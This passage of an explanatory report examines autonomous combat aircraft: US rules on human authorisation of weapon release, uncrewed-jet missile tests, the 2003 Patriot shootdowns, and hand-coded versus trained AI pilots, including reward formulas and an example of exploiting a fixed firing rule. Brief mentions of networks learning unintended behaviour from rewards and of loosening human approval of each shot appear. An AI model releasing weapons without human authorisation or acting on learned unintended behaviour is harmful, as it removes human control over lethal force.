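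The policy may soon change. A memorandum on military AI that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That period ended in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of the month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays reporting by The Washington Post, so the 2023 text was still current.

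NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that Bloomberg reporters saw. The revision suggests the Pentagon is leaning toward more autonomy. It foresees AI starting actions while humans monitor, and says fast future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing the present, so this reply need not contradict the doctrine's account of the future.

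Practice may also fall short of policy. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the result still matters for a weapon whose targets or surroundings may change after testing.

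### Missile shots by uncrewed jets

The Air Force has promised more human control over the Collaborative Combat Aircraft than the directive requires. According to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, the Air Force said that the jets won't deploy weapons autonomously and that a human operator, who has command of the aircraft at all times, decides whether to release them.

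General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, described the July 2026 test a little differently. In remarks that New Atlas quoted, he said the jets can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". The two descriptions agree if those parameters are a named target and a fire order, but the pilot has handed over much more control if they are a box of airspace and a time limit.

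In that test, a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. The software had already found the target, locked on and worked out an intercept course, and it released the weapon after the order. Three other uncrewed jets have fired air-to-air missiles since late 2025.

| Date | Aircraft | Shot | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kizilelma (Turkey) | Radar-guided missile at an aerial target | Unclear |
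| December 2025 | MQ-28 Ghost Bat (Australia) | AIM-120, hit an aerial target | An operator aboard an E-7A radar plane, according to Boeing, the jet's maker |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A (United States) | Inert AIM-120 at a simulated target | A supervisor on the ground |
| November 2026 | YFQ-42A (United States) | AIM-120 at a simulated target | A human operator, under Air Force policy |

Accounts of the Turkish test differ. UNIAN's Ukrainian report *Безпілотний винищувач США вперше відстрілявся ракетою "повітря-повітря" AMRAAM (відео)* describes a simulated hit on an F-16 in November 2025, whereas Rogoway counts Kizilelma among the drones that have actually fired. These were probably separate trials in the same month. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the latest American shot was also at a virtual target. Before that shot, the Air Force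 had flown the jet with inert missiles to check that it carried out operator commands precisely.

These shots show that an uncrewed jet can launch a missile and that a person can authorise the launch remotely. They provide almost no evidence about choosing targets, because the testers knew the target in advance and the American tests took place in secluded airspace, where there was little else to hit by mistake.

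The promise that a human will authorize each weapon release also depends partly on how the Air Force uses the jets. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a smaller drone from Anduril, which makes the YFQ-44A. Anduril markets the Altius as able to fly a whole mission with an operator who only supervises, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. A commander could loosen a restriction like that without needing a new aircraft.

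### Kendall's statement and the objections

After flying in an AI-controlled F-16 in May 2024, Kendall told reporters he had seen enough to trust the still-learning AI to decide whether to launch weapons. Copp also quoted a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Arms-control experts and humanitarian groups feared that AI might one day drop bombs that kill people without consulting a human. Kendall replied that humans would always oversee the use of weapons.

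His statement and his reply are compatible only if oversight can mean less than approving each shot. A commander who decides where to send the jet, what it may attack and when it must stop is overseeing it in one sense, even if the software decides to launch a missile. Many of the objectors would say this isn't enough, because nobody has judged the particular aircraft the missile hits.

The flight was also poor evidence for the trust he expressed. For about an hour, he watched software manoeuvre against one F-16 that everyone knew was the opponent. That might reasonably persuade someone that the software could fly a dogfight, but the exercise didn't test whether it would hold fire when an ally's transponder failed.

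The objection is harder to apply to air combat than to bombing, because fighters usually attack other military aircraft and there are far fewer civilians in the sky than in a city. In November 2026 the Red Cross called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans, and for restrictions on all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A weapon that attacks only aircraft might escape the proposed ban on targeting humans, even though the aircraft it attacks may have pilots. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons could be a larger obstacle for a jet under learned control, if its developers can't foresee what it will treat as a target.

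Critics also worry about who would answer for a mistake. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said in September 2026 that weak rules could increase civilian casualties and reduce accountability, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*. The United States replies that people remain responsible, since the directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. That works fairly well when a commander approves a reckless class of targets, but less well when the class is sensible and the software wrongly identifies an airliner as part of it.

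Governments haven't settled who should decide to fire. American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft UN text a requirement that a person check certain AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In November 2026 countries agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but they did not authorize negotiations on a binding treaty.

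### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Human supervision doesn't always prevent mistaken attacks, though both sides in this argument tend to treat it as valuable as long as there is time for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews supervising Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The batteries' computers classified approaching objects using rules that engineers had written, not a neural network.

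On 23 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew challenged it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported several causes. Engineers had based the classification rules on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which made the rules far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so its crew lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought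 that if the battery's crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The NASA drone pilots typically needed less than a minute to respond to an alert. The Patriot crew had time to choose whether to press a button, but they had almost no information beyond the computer's own label to judge whether it was right. Another minute would have helped mainly by giving the computer a chance to correct itself.

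On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, that was enough for it to fire. The people involved apparently didn't understand that the order was a decision to fire.

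In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked badly, that crews knew too little about the air traffic around them, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

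Those numbers make even a very accurate classifier dangerous. Suppose it mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000 and never misses a real missile. Over the war it would produce about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An uncrewed jet would have the same problem wherever friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy ones.

The shootdowns suggest that neither a human supervisor nor readable rules are enough to make automation safe. Anyone with access could have read the Tornado rule before the war, but it was still too broad. Being able to read the rule did help the British board identify the faulty criteria afterwards and say how to narrow them. With a trained network, investigators might find that it had mistaken a descending jet for a missile but be unable to work out why.

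An uncrewed jet has one advantage over the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was coming at them, because it has nobody aboard. Its designers can make it hold fire and risk being shot down while it waits for a better identification, unless it is protecting a crewed fighter nearby.

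## The case for hand-coded rules

The Patriot shootdowns show that written rules can fail badly, and supporters of hand-coded control for fighters can accept this. They claim that written rules can fight well enough, and that people can find and fix a bad rule more easily than a fault in a neural network. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers already know the physics of flight, so a program can calculate what its jet is able to do.
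2. Air forces have already written down their tactics, so nobody needs a network to discover them.
3. Missiles decide many fights, so very fine manoeuvring matters less than a dogfight tournament suggests.
4. People can read written rules and test them.
5. So written rules may be good enough, and easier to trust.

Hand-coded rules could lose to trained networks most of the time and still be good enough for the missions an air force has in mind.

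People who defend part of this argument are easier to find than people who defend all of it. Verney and Vinçotte, the retired French officers, come close because they prefer rule-based software in very intense combat. The writers in Aerospace America want uncrewed fighters to build on "the foundation of deterministic behaviors" that drones already have, but they also see reinforcement learning as a way to train software in manoeuvres, target selection and weapon use. Collins Aerospace is one of the companies writing software for the Air Force's uncrewed jets, and its product page, *Collaborative Mission Autonomy*, presents "certifiable and standardized" tactics as a way to make the software predictable.

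Others want the benefits of hand-coded rules but don't ask for the rules themselves. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lieutenant General Cropsey said that a human has to be able to "intuitively assess the inputs and the outputs" of the software. In Aerospace America's *Global Panel Addresses Tough Questions as Collaborative AI-Enabled Aircraft Programs Advance*, van Timmeren, a manager at Anduril, said that many people who test aircraft are "very uncomfortable" with AI pilots because they like to see things happen a certain way.

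### A formula for catching another aircraft

Proportional navigation is a good example of how much one written formula can do. Engineers developed it for guided missiles in the 1940s, and most homing missiles still use some version of it. It relies on something sailors have long known: if another ship stays on the same bearing while getting closer, the two ships will collide. A pursuer who wants a collision therefore has to stop the line of sight, the imaginary line from pursuer to target, from rotating. The formula is

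turn rate = N × rotation rate of the line of sight

where N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose a jet flying at 1,000 feet per second points straight at a target 10,000 feet away that is crossing from left to right at 500 feet per second. The line of sight rotates to the right at 500/10,000 = 0.05 radians per second, or 2.9 degrees per second. With N = 3, the jet turns right at 8.6 degrees per second. As it turns, its nose moves ahead of the target and its sideways speed approaches the target's, so the line of sight rotates more slowly and the formula gives a gentler turn.

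| Time | Distance to target | Rotation of line of sight | Jet's turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10,000 feet | 2.9° per second | 8.6° per second |
| 4 seconds | 6,250 feet | 1.7° per second | 5.0° per second |
| 8 seconds | 3,000 feet | 0.6° per second | 1.9° per second |

If the target turns, the line of sight starts rotating again and the jet corrects, so the program never has to predict where the target will be. The program can also use known physics to check that its jet can fly the turn. In a level turn at speed V and turn rate ω (in radians per second), the pilot feels √(1 + (Vω/g)²) times normal gravity. For the first turn in the example, this is about 4.8, well within the 9 that an F-16 can manage.

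The same example shows why one formula isn't enough for a dogfight. After eight seconds the jet is at the far edge of the gun range used in the AlphaDogfight Trials, but its nose points about 27 degrees ahead of the target, so the target is far outside the gun's 2-degree cone. The jet can't shoot the target and is on course to collide with it in under four seconds. That course would be excellent for a missile with a warhead, but a fighter needs a different formula for aiming the gun, another for avoiding a collision, and a way to decide which to use and when to switch.

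### Three loops and a state machine

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which ran the AlphaDogfight Trials for DARPA, wrote several programs that make such decisions, to serve as practice opponents for the competing teams. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a range of them, starting with "Zombie", which flew straight and level at a fixed speed whatever its opponent did.

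The more capable hand-coded agents used three nested control loops. The outer loop compares the two jets' positions, speeds and headings and picks a speed and change of heading. It sorts situations into a handful of cases by distance and angle, each with a fixed command that the programmers tuned by hand until it worked acceptably. For example, if the opponent is more than 10 miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose, the agent flies directly at it at maximum speed. The middle loop holds the resulting targets for heading, altitude and speed, which other parts of the program can override. The inner loop turns these targets into stick and throttle movements.

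Suppose the jet is heading due east and the opponent is 12 miles away, 40 degrees to the right. The outer loop finds the matching case and asks for full speed and a 40-degree right turn. The middle loop sets the target heading to 130 degrees on the compass. The controller then works on the error, the difference between the heading it has and the heading it wants. APL used a standard method called proportional-integral-derivative control, which adds up three terms: one for the present error, one for the error accumulated so far, and one for how fast the error is changing. If the first term calls for 1.5 degrees of bank per degree of error, the jet banks 60 degrees at the start and only 15 degrees when 10 degrees of turn remain. The third term eases the jet out of the turn so that it doesn't swing past, and the second corrects a jet that keeps settling slightly off its heading. (The 1.5 is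 invented for the example.)

APL's most advanced hand-coded agent, BUD FSM, adds a small finite-state machine on top of this. The state machine identifies the situation in the fight and selects a strategy, which still controls the aircraft through targets for heading, altitude and speed. When BUD FSM detects an opponent closing from behind, it can select a strategy called "flare", which slows the aircraft rapidly to make the opponent overshoot. After a lost fight, an engineer can look up which strategy the program had selected and which condition triggered it.

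APL used BUD FSM to simulate a novice pilot and a network trained by self-play to simulate an expert. This ranking is weak evidence of how good hand-coded rules can get, because APL needed a simple, predictable opponent for the early rounds, and a small state machine with a few hand-tuned cases was enough.

### What earlier rule-based pilots achieved

Dogfighting programs long predate deep learning. Pope and colleagues trace research on air combat algorithms back to the 1950s, and some of these programs fought humans.

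In the early 1970s, NASA's Langley Research Center had a simulator with two large domes in which two pilots could fly against each other. The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic program, which George Burgin and colleagues wrote for NASA, could replace one of the pilots. At short intervals it predicted where the opponent would be, projected its own jet forward along several possible manoeuvres, and scored each result with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent would be in front, whether its own jet would be behind the opponent's wings, and whether the opponent could see it. If a hard left turn earned three yeses, a climb two and flying straight on only one, the program turned left. The program was adaptive in that it responded to the situation, but it didn't learn from experience, because people had chosen the questions and how much each answer counted.

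*Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation* (1988), by Burgin and L. B. Sidor, describes a later version of the program that relied more on explicit if-then rules. McGrew, How and colleagues, who were working on a competing method at MIT, wrote in 2010 that the program had succeeded in simulated combat against humans, but that programmers had to hand-code experienced pilots' preferences and found the program slow and difficult to adjust. Its success against pilots in a dome simulator is decent evidence that rules can handle a one-on-one dogfight, but weaker evidence about a real fight, because the program knew exactly where its opponent was.

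Randolph Jones, John Laird and colleagues described a much broader system, TacAir-Soar, in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1999). It had more than 5,000 if-then rules, organised under goals such as flying an intercept or following a leader, and could fly most of the missions that American fixed-wing military aircraft flew. In a large simulated exercise in October 1997, it flew more than 700 missions in about 48 hours, communicated with human controllers and accepted new orders in flight.

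Its developers wanted the software to behave like a competent pilot in exercises, not to beat the best pilots, so the 700 missions measure breadth and reliability rather than combat skill. But doctrine-based rules are meant to provide breadth, and the dogfighting networks in the AlphaDogfight Trials never had to refuel, escort a bomber or follow an unexpected order.

### ALPHA, written by people and tuned by a machine

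ALPHA, which Nicholas Ernest, David Carroll and colleagues presented in 2016, has the most impressive record of any program in this tradition and is also the hardest to classify. It used fuzzy rules, like the one in the earlier overshoot example, to control groups of simulated uncrewed jets in missile combat.

In October 2015 Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew against ALPHA in a simulator. According to the University of Cincinnati, where Ernest had studied, Lee couldn't score a kill, and ALPHA shot him down every time in long engagements. He called it the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI he had seen. Pope and colleagues mention what appears to be the same contest. They describe the losing pilot as a graduate of the Air Force weapons school and the simulation as AFSIM, an Air Force program for modelling whole missions.

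Lee may not have been the expert fighter pilot that retellings of this result often describe. The university called him an instructor and air battle manager with considerable fighter experience, and an air battle manager mainly directs fighters from elsewhere. The evidence also comes from one person, who fought in a simulator that ALPHA's developers had set up and reported on a system they were promoting. Still, the contest shows that fuzzy rules could coordinate several aircraft in missile combat well enough to beat someone who knew the subject. Such coordination is harder than the one-on-one gunfight in the AlphaDogfight Trials, although AFSIM models flight in less detail.

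Writing a rule by hand for every combination of inputs would have been impractical. If a decision depends on ten inputs, such as distance, relative speed and remaining missiles, and each has five levels from "very low" to "very high", there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 9.8 million. ALPHA's designers split the problem into a tree of small fuzzy systems, each of which takes a few inputs and passes its answer to the next. With two inputs per system, nine systems can combine all ten inputs, and each needs only 25 rules, for a total of 225. The drawback is that inputs in different branches can interact only through the summaries their branches pass on.

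A genetic algorithm then tuned the rules. It creates many versions with different settings, runs each through simulated fights, keeps the best, mixes their settings, adds some random changes and repeats. For example, one rule makes a jet slow down when an enemy is both "in pursuit" and "close". Suppose closeness is 1 at 1,000 feet or less and falls steadily to 0 at 5,000 feet. An enemy at 2,600 feet then has a closeness of 0.6. If the rule's threshold is 0.5 and the enemy is clearly in pursuit, the jet slows down. If the algorithm moves the outer limit from 5,000 feet to 4,000, the same enemy's closeness drops to 0.47 and the jet keeps its speed. Although the algorithm chose the new limit, a person can still open the file, find the number and see what it does.

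ALPHA is therefore only partly hand-coded, because people didn't settle all of its rules, but it isn't a neural network either. The case for hand-coded rules tends to treat "a person wrote it" and "a person can read it" as the same property. ALPHA fits the second description much better than the first, and step 4 of the argument requires only that people can read the rules. An air force that wants to inspect its software could accept a machine's help in writing the rules, as long as people can still read them.

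However, tuning can make the rules harder to understand. If it widens the definition of "close" to include an enemy 12 miles away, an engineer who reads "IF enemy close" will misunderstand the rule unless they also check the definition. And when the program blends the outputs of hundreds of rules, an engineer may not be able to tell what the jet will do from reading any one of them.

Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2022) describe another hybrid, the agent Aurora Flight Sciences entered in the AlphaDogfight Trials. It combined reinforcement learning, expert systems, written rules and traditional guidance and control, so it could use existing knowledge of flight while still learning from training. DARPA's overview of the tournament placed the competitors on a scale from pure machine learning through hybrids to expert systems.

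### Known physics and written tactics

A pilot who knows the physics of flight may still not know how to win, because the best move depends on what the opponent will do next. For the same reason, nobody has worked out a perfect strategy for chess, even though its rules are well known. Pope and colleagues describe attempts to solve air combat mathematically with game theory and other optimisation methods. Many of these attempts had to simplify the algorithm or the simulated world to get an approximate answer in reasonable time.

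Known physics helps learned control as well as hand-coded rules, because the simulators in which networks train use the same equations as the hand-coded formulas. Step 1 is true, but it supports hand-coded rules only for tasks where a formula gives the answer, such as intercepting a target that flies predictably.

Written tactics pose a different problem because they were meant for human readers with judgement. In an award application about a military programme to team uncrewed jets with fighter pilots, Collins Aerospace (2024) reported that pilots discussing tactics tend to say "it depends". A supplier with tactical expertise had to get them to explain what it depended on before the engineers could program anything. Pilots may also be unable to explain, and the script then lacks essential knowledge, as Gorton and colleagues warned. Programmers may not notice what is missing until the software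 meets a situation that requires it.

Missing knowledge leaves gaps between rules, but some are easy to find. If the rules sort every fight by distance and angle, a computer can check that each combination has a command. It can also find thresholds where a small change in either one abruptly changes the jet's behavior. In APL's example, the agent flies straight at a distant opponent at 59 degrees off the nose, but another case applies at 61 degrees. An opponent that stays near 60 degrees could make the jet switch back and forth between two commands. Programmers can fix this by having the jet leave the first case only when the angle reaches 65 degrees and return only when it falls to 55.

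The more dangerous gaps involve things the programmer never measured. A complete table of distances and angles has no entry for an enemy who is flying badly on purpose to draw the jet towards a second aircraft. A trained network can have the same gap if no second aircraft appeared in its training, so this weakens the case for rules only if training covers more situations than programmers do. It often will, since a network can train on millions of simulated positions that nobody would have thought to describe. But DeMay and colleagues, who trained networks themselves, noted a similar weakness in learned control, where a network often picks up unintended behaviour when developers add expert advice to the reward.

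### Missiles and the value of fine flying

There is good historical evidence that missiles decide many fights. American pilots scored only two gun kills in the 1991 Gulf War, both against helicopters, and Stillion's longer record suggests that agility has become less valuable. If the hard part of a dogfight is keeping a twisting target within a 2-degree cone, and jets rarely need to do that, a highly trained network loses much of its advantage.

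Missile combat still involves manoeuvring, but the manoeuvres are coarser. A pilot may turn side-on to an enemy radar to make the jet harder to track, or turn away to outrun a missile. Each manoeuvre takes a sentence to describe and a few lines of code to program. Deciding when to use them is hard because the enemy's position, weapons and intentions are uncertain. The shift to missiles therefore weakens the case for a neural network that directly controls the jet's movements, but it may strengthen the case for one that helps with tactics. Gorton and colleagues recommended more machine-learning research on combat beyond visual range and on cooperation between several aircraft.

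### Opponents who learn the pattern

In *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), a retired F-16 pilot who works for the software company Shield AI writes that experience in the jet teaches above all that "the enemy gets a vote". His company sells an alternative to simple scripts, but pilots have long made the same point, and written rules are especially vulnerable to an enemy who does something they don't anticipate.

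Suppose an uncrewed jet always fires at 20 nautical miles. Its missile flies at Mach 3 and can cover 25 miles before it runs out of energy. An opponent approaches at Mach 0.9 until the jet fires, then turns and flies away at the same speed. To catch it, the missile would have to fly 20 × 3/(3 − 0.9), or about 28.6 miles, so it falls short. This calculation ignores the time the turn takes, which would help the missile a little. An opponent who has learned the rule can repeat this maneuver until the jet has no missiles left.

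Programmers could respond by lowering the firing distance to 17 miles, where the missile can just catch a fleeing jet, although this gives the enemy a chance to shoot first. They could also add a rule that makes the jet hold fire against any opponent that has already turned away twice. Or they could have the jet choose its firing distance at random between 14 and 20 miles. Since the missile can catch a fleeing jet if fired from within 17.5 miles, an opponent trying to draw the shot would then face a missile it can't outrun about 58 per cent of the time.

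Software can be readable without being predictable to an enemy. With a random firing distance, the jet can respond differently to the same input, but anyone can still read the rule. Engineers can make the random choices repeatable in tests by starting the random-number generator from a recorded value.

A frozen neural network can also behave in predictable patterns, and an opponent could find them by fighting it often enough or stealing a copy. Learned control has an advantage here only if developers can retrain it faster than programmers can rewrite rules, or if its patterns are harder to spot. APL gave its agents to the competing teams before the first round of the trials so that the teams could train against them. Trained agents had thousands of chances to find the weak points of a fixed program like BUD FSM. Real enemies would get far fewer, at least until they captured a jet or its software.

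Gorton and colleagues report that the scripted enemies in pilot training simulators act predictably, and that instructors have to take over many of their actions by hand to give pilots useful practice. But these simulators often use simple scripts, so they don't show how unpredictable a scripted opponent could be if developers made a serious effort to write one.

### Reading five thousand rules

A single written rule is easy to inspect, but rules that are each sensible can be dangerous in combination. For example, a jet might have rules to slow down when an enemy closes from behind, dive when its speed gets too low, and climb when it gets too near the ground. If an enemy closes from behind while the jet is flying at 2,500 feet, the jet slows down. The speed rule then makes it dive, and the altitude rule makes it pull up, which slows it further. The jet may end up low and slow in front of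 the enemy, switching between diving and climbing. Giving the altitude rule priority stops the switching, but the jet then tries to climb without enough speed.

A program of 5,000 rules contains about 12.5 million pairs of rules. Most pairs never apply at the same moment, but nobody can confirm this by reading the code. Developers have to run the program in simulation and look for faults, as they would with a neural network. Written rules are easier to fix after a failure. An engineer can trace a jet's wavering to, say, three lines of code, change one and predict most of the effect, whereas retraining a network to fix one fault can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

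Some faults don't depend on whether the AI pilot is hand-coded or learned. When Collins Aerospace connected its software to the aircraft's hardware on the ground, it found an undocumented mismatch in the flight-control unit that inspecting the rules or the network wouldn't have exposed. By the company's account, the mismatch would have been catastrophic in flight.

### The cost of many aircraft

The number of hand-coded rules can grow quickly with the number of opponents. A one-on-one fight divided into four bands of distance, six of angle, three of relative speed and three of relative height has 216 cases. With two opponents there are 216², or 46,656, and with four there are nearly 2.2 billion, before counting any friendly aircraft.

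Programmers can avoid writing out every case by having the program deal with the most threatening opponent first, assign one target to each friendly jet, or break the fight into smaller tasks. Gorton and colleagues describe a kind of script called a behaviour transition network, in which a step such as "intercept" can itself be a script. A condition in the larger script can interrupt the smaller one, so programmers don't have to repeat "stop if a missile is coming" in every task. Several aircraft can coordinate by posting messages to a shared board. These methods keep the number of rules manageable, but they miss cases where the right response to one opponent depends on exactly where another is.

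The Collins programme gives some idea of the work involved, though the company doesn't reveal how much of its software consists of hand-coded rules. Its engineers derived more than 1,800 system requirements and found that behaviour built for one use rarely applied directly to another. The first mission took about 12 months. By the final phase, the team finished the behaviour for two missions in under nine months, partly by reusing earlier work. These figures come from an application for an industry prize, so they probably show the programme at its best. If they are roughly right, adapting the software gets faster with experience but still takes months, which matters when an enemy changes tactics every few weeks.

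### What flies the Air Force's uncrewed jets

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme already divides the software into two parts, which Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Flight autonomy, which each aircraft's maker supplies, keeps the jet flying safely and is closely tied to its safety-critical systems. Mission autonomy acts as the pilot and turns a human's orders into commands for the flight software. A government-owned standard defines the connection between them, so the Air Force can replace the mission software without changing the aircraft. In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A switched in mid-flight from Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, to Anduril's own, Lattice.

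This division suits people who want written rules for the tasks that must never fail. Flight autonomy probably consists mainly of control laws written by engineers, as in other fly-by-wire jets, though Helfrich didn't say so. Shield AI (2025) has added another safeguard between Hivemind and the flight controls. It steps in if one of Hivemind's commands risks a collision with the ground or another aircraft. Van Timmeren of Anduril also suggested filtering out unsafe commands, though he thought this could make the whole system less deterministic. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* describes a similar safeguard on the modified F-16 that flew AI dogfights. The jet's software had learned to fight in a simulation with no penalty for overstressing the aircraft, so the team added limits before it flew.

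It is much less clear how much of the mission autonomy is hand-coded and how much is learned. Shield AI has a strong background in learned control because it bought Heron Systems, which won the AlphaDogfight Trials and, as Janes reported, applied reinforcement learning to jets. Contrary Research's *Shield AI*, a profile written for investors, reports that Hivemind flies the aircraft using algorithms for planning, mapping and state estimation, and uses reinforcement learning to find and carry out winning strategies. That would be hybrid control, with learning used for tactics rather than for moving the control surfaces. But the profile covers Hivemind in general, including its use on small drones inside buildings, and doesn't establish what the company has installed in a CCA. When Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract for the programme in June, it said that Hivemind could respond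 to unexpected conditions and carry out tactics with other aircraft, but did not say which of these abilities came from training.

Collins, whose Sidekick software has flown the YFQ-42A, promises both standardised tactics and "novel behaviors" when something unexpected happens. Standardised tactics suggest written rules, and novel behaviour doesn't have to come from learning, because a planning program with no neural network can also produce a manoeuvre that nobody wrote down, as a satnav finds a route that nobody programmed. Anduril has revealed even less about how Lattice reaches its decisions. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a demonstration in which a drone found an enemy J-35, a Chinese stealth fighter, and fired after a human gave permission. Any of the three methods of control could have done this.

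The people who will use the jets want the software's decisions explained, whether it is hand-coded or learned. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the jets, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wants to debrief the software after each flight by asking a large language model to explain its actions. That tool is still in development. A log of which rules applied would already answer part of his question for a rule-based pilot, but if the pilot is a trained network, the language model might give a fluent explanation that has little to do with what the network computed.

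At the end of September 2026 Helfrich said the Air Force was "getting close" to narrowing its choice of mission software, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*. By November Hivemind had flown several of the jets together in tactics for combat beyond visual range, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* and Stassis's (2026) *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. These flights would be impressive engineering with either hand-coded or learned control, but they don't favour one over the other, because TacAir-Soar's written rules could handle formation flying and set tactics in simulation in 1997.

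## Learned pilots in simulated dogfights

Learned control has its best record in close combat with guns, where small differences in aim and timing can decide a fight. Much of that record comes from the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. Lockheed Martin's entry, PHANG-MAN (Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers), finished second. Its engineers published the reward formulas, the training schedule and their explanation of why it lost the final.

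### How Lockheed Martin built its pilot

PHANG-MAN consists of three networks that can each fly the jet and a fourth, the selector, that chooses which one flies. Fifty times per simulated second, the chosen network takes in numbers describing both aircraft, including altitude, speed, attitude, the distance between them and how far each nose is from pointing at the other jet. It also receives the change in many of these numbers over the past fifth of a second. It outputs four numbers, which control the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. After every fifth command, the selector uses a shorter list of inputs to decide whether to keep the same network or switch to another.

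Pope and colleagues gave the three networks different fighting styles by rewarding them for different things. Most of the rewards depend on two angles. The track angle is how far the jet's nose points away from the opponent. The adverse angle is how far round the jet is from the opponent's tail, so at 0 degrees the jet is directly behind the opponent and at 180 degrees it is directly in front.

The network called Control Zone learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. At each step, the term that rewards its position is

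(θ − 2) × S(φ) − θ + 1

where θ is the track angle and φ the adverse angle, each divided by 180 so that it runs from 0 to 1, and S(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−18(φ − 0.5))). S is almost 0 when the jet is behind the opponent and almost 1 when it is in front.

| Position of the jet | Reward with its nose on the opponent | Reward with its nose 90 degrees off |
|---|---|---|
| Directly behind the opponent | 1 | 0.5 |
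| Level with the opponent's wing | 0 | −0.25 |
| Directly in front of the opponent | −1 | −1 |

Under this term, a jet directly in front of its opponent loses a point whichever way it is facing, and can improve its score only by leaving that position. The formula expresses the traditional aim of a dogfight without specifying the turns needed to achieve it. A separate term rewards hits from any direction, so a head-on shot within range could still raise the network's total reward.

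Control Zone's remaining terms reward closing in from behind and penalise being hit, getting too close behind and flying low. A jet lost the fight if it went below 1,000 feet. The penalty for low flying already reached half its strength at 1,300 feet, which in effect gave the jet a safety margin.

The other two networks, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, are not rewarded for getting behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side. At each step they lose θ^(4/9) points for pointing away from the opponent. The exponent makes the last few degrees count for more. Bringing the nose from 18 degrees off target to 1.8 degrees reduces the penalty by 0.23 points per step, whereas a penalty proportional to the angle would fall by 0.09. The larger reduction helps a network learn to aim a gun whose cone is only 2 degrees wide.

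The two shooters are rewarded differently for hits. Aggressive Shooter's reward is larger at short distances, while Conservative Shooter's doesn't vary with distance. The tournament's damage formula favours short distances much more steeply than Aggressive Shooter's reward does, giving 0.8 per second at 1,000 feet but only 0.04 at 2,900. In practice, Aggressive Shooter took the most damaging shots at some risk to itself, and Conservative Shooter tried to hold a firing position even when it was scoring little.

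Early in training, a network rarely hits anything. The engineers therefore started the shooters' practice fights with one jet already in the other's gun zone. They also gave both jets ten times the normal health, so that fights lasted longer and produced more examples of hitting and being hit. This second change probably contributed to their loss in the final.

### A month of practice fights

The engineers trained all four networks with soft actor-critic. As the program fights, it records each situation, the commands it gave, the reward it received and the situation that followed. An extra network, the critic, learns from these records to estimate how much reward a command will eventually bring in a given situation. Training then shifts the flying network towards the commands that the critic scores highly.

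The "soft" part is a bonus for varied choices. The method maximises the sum of r + αH, where r is the reward, H measures how evenly the network spreads its choices, and α sets the size of the bonus. If turning left and turning right look equally good, the network keeps trying both and may later learn that one is better.

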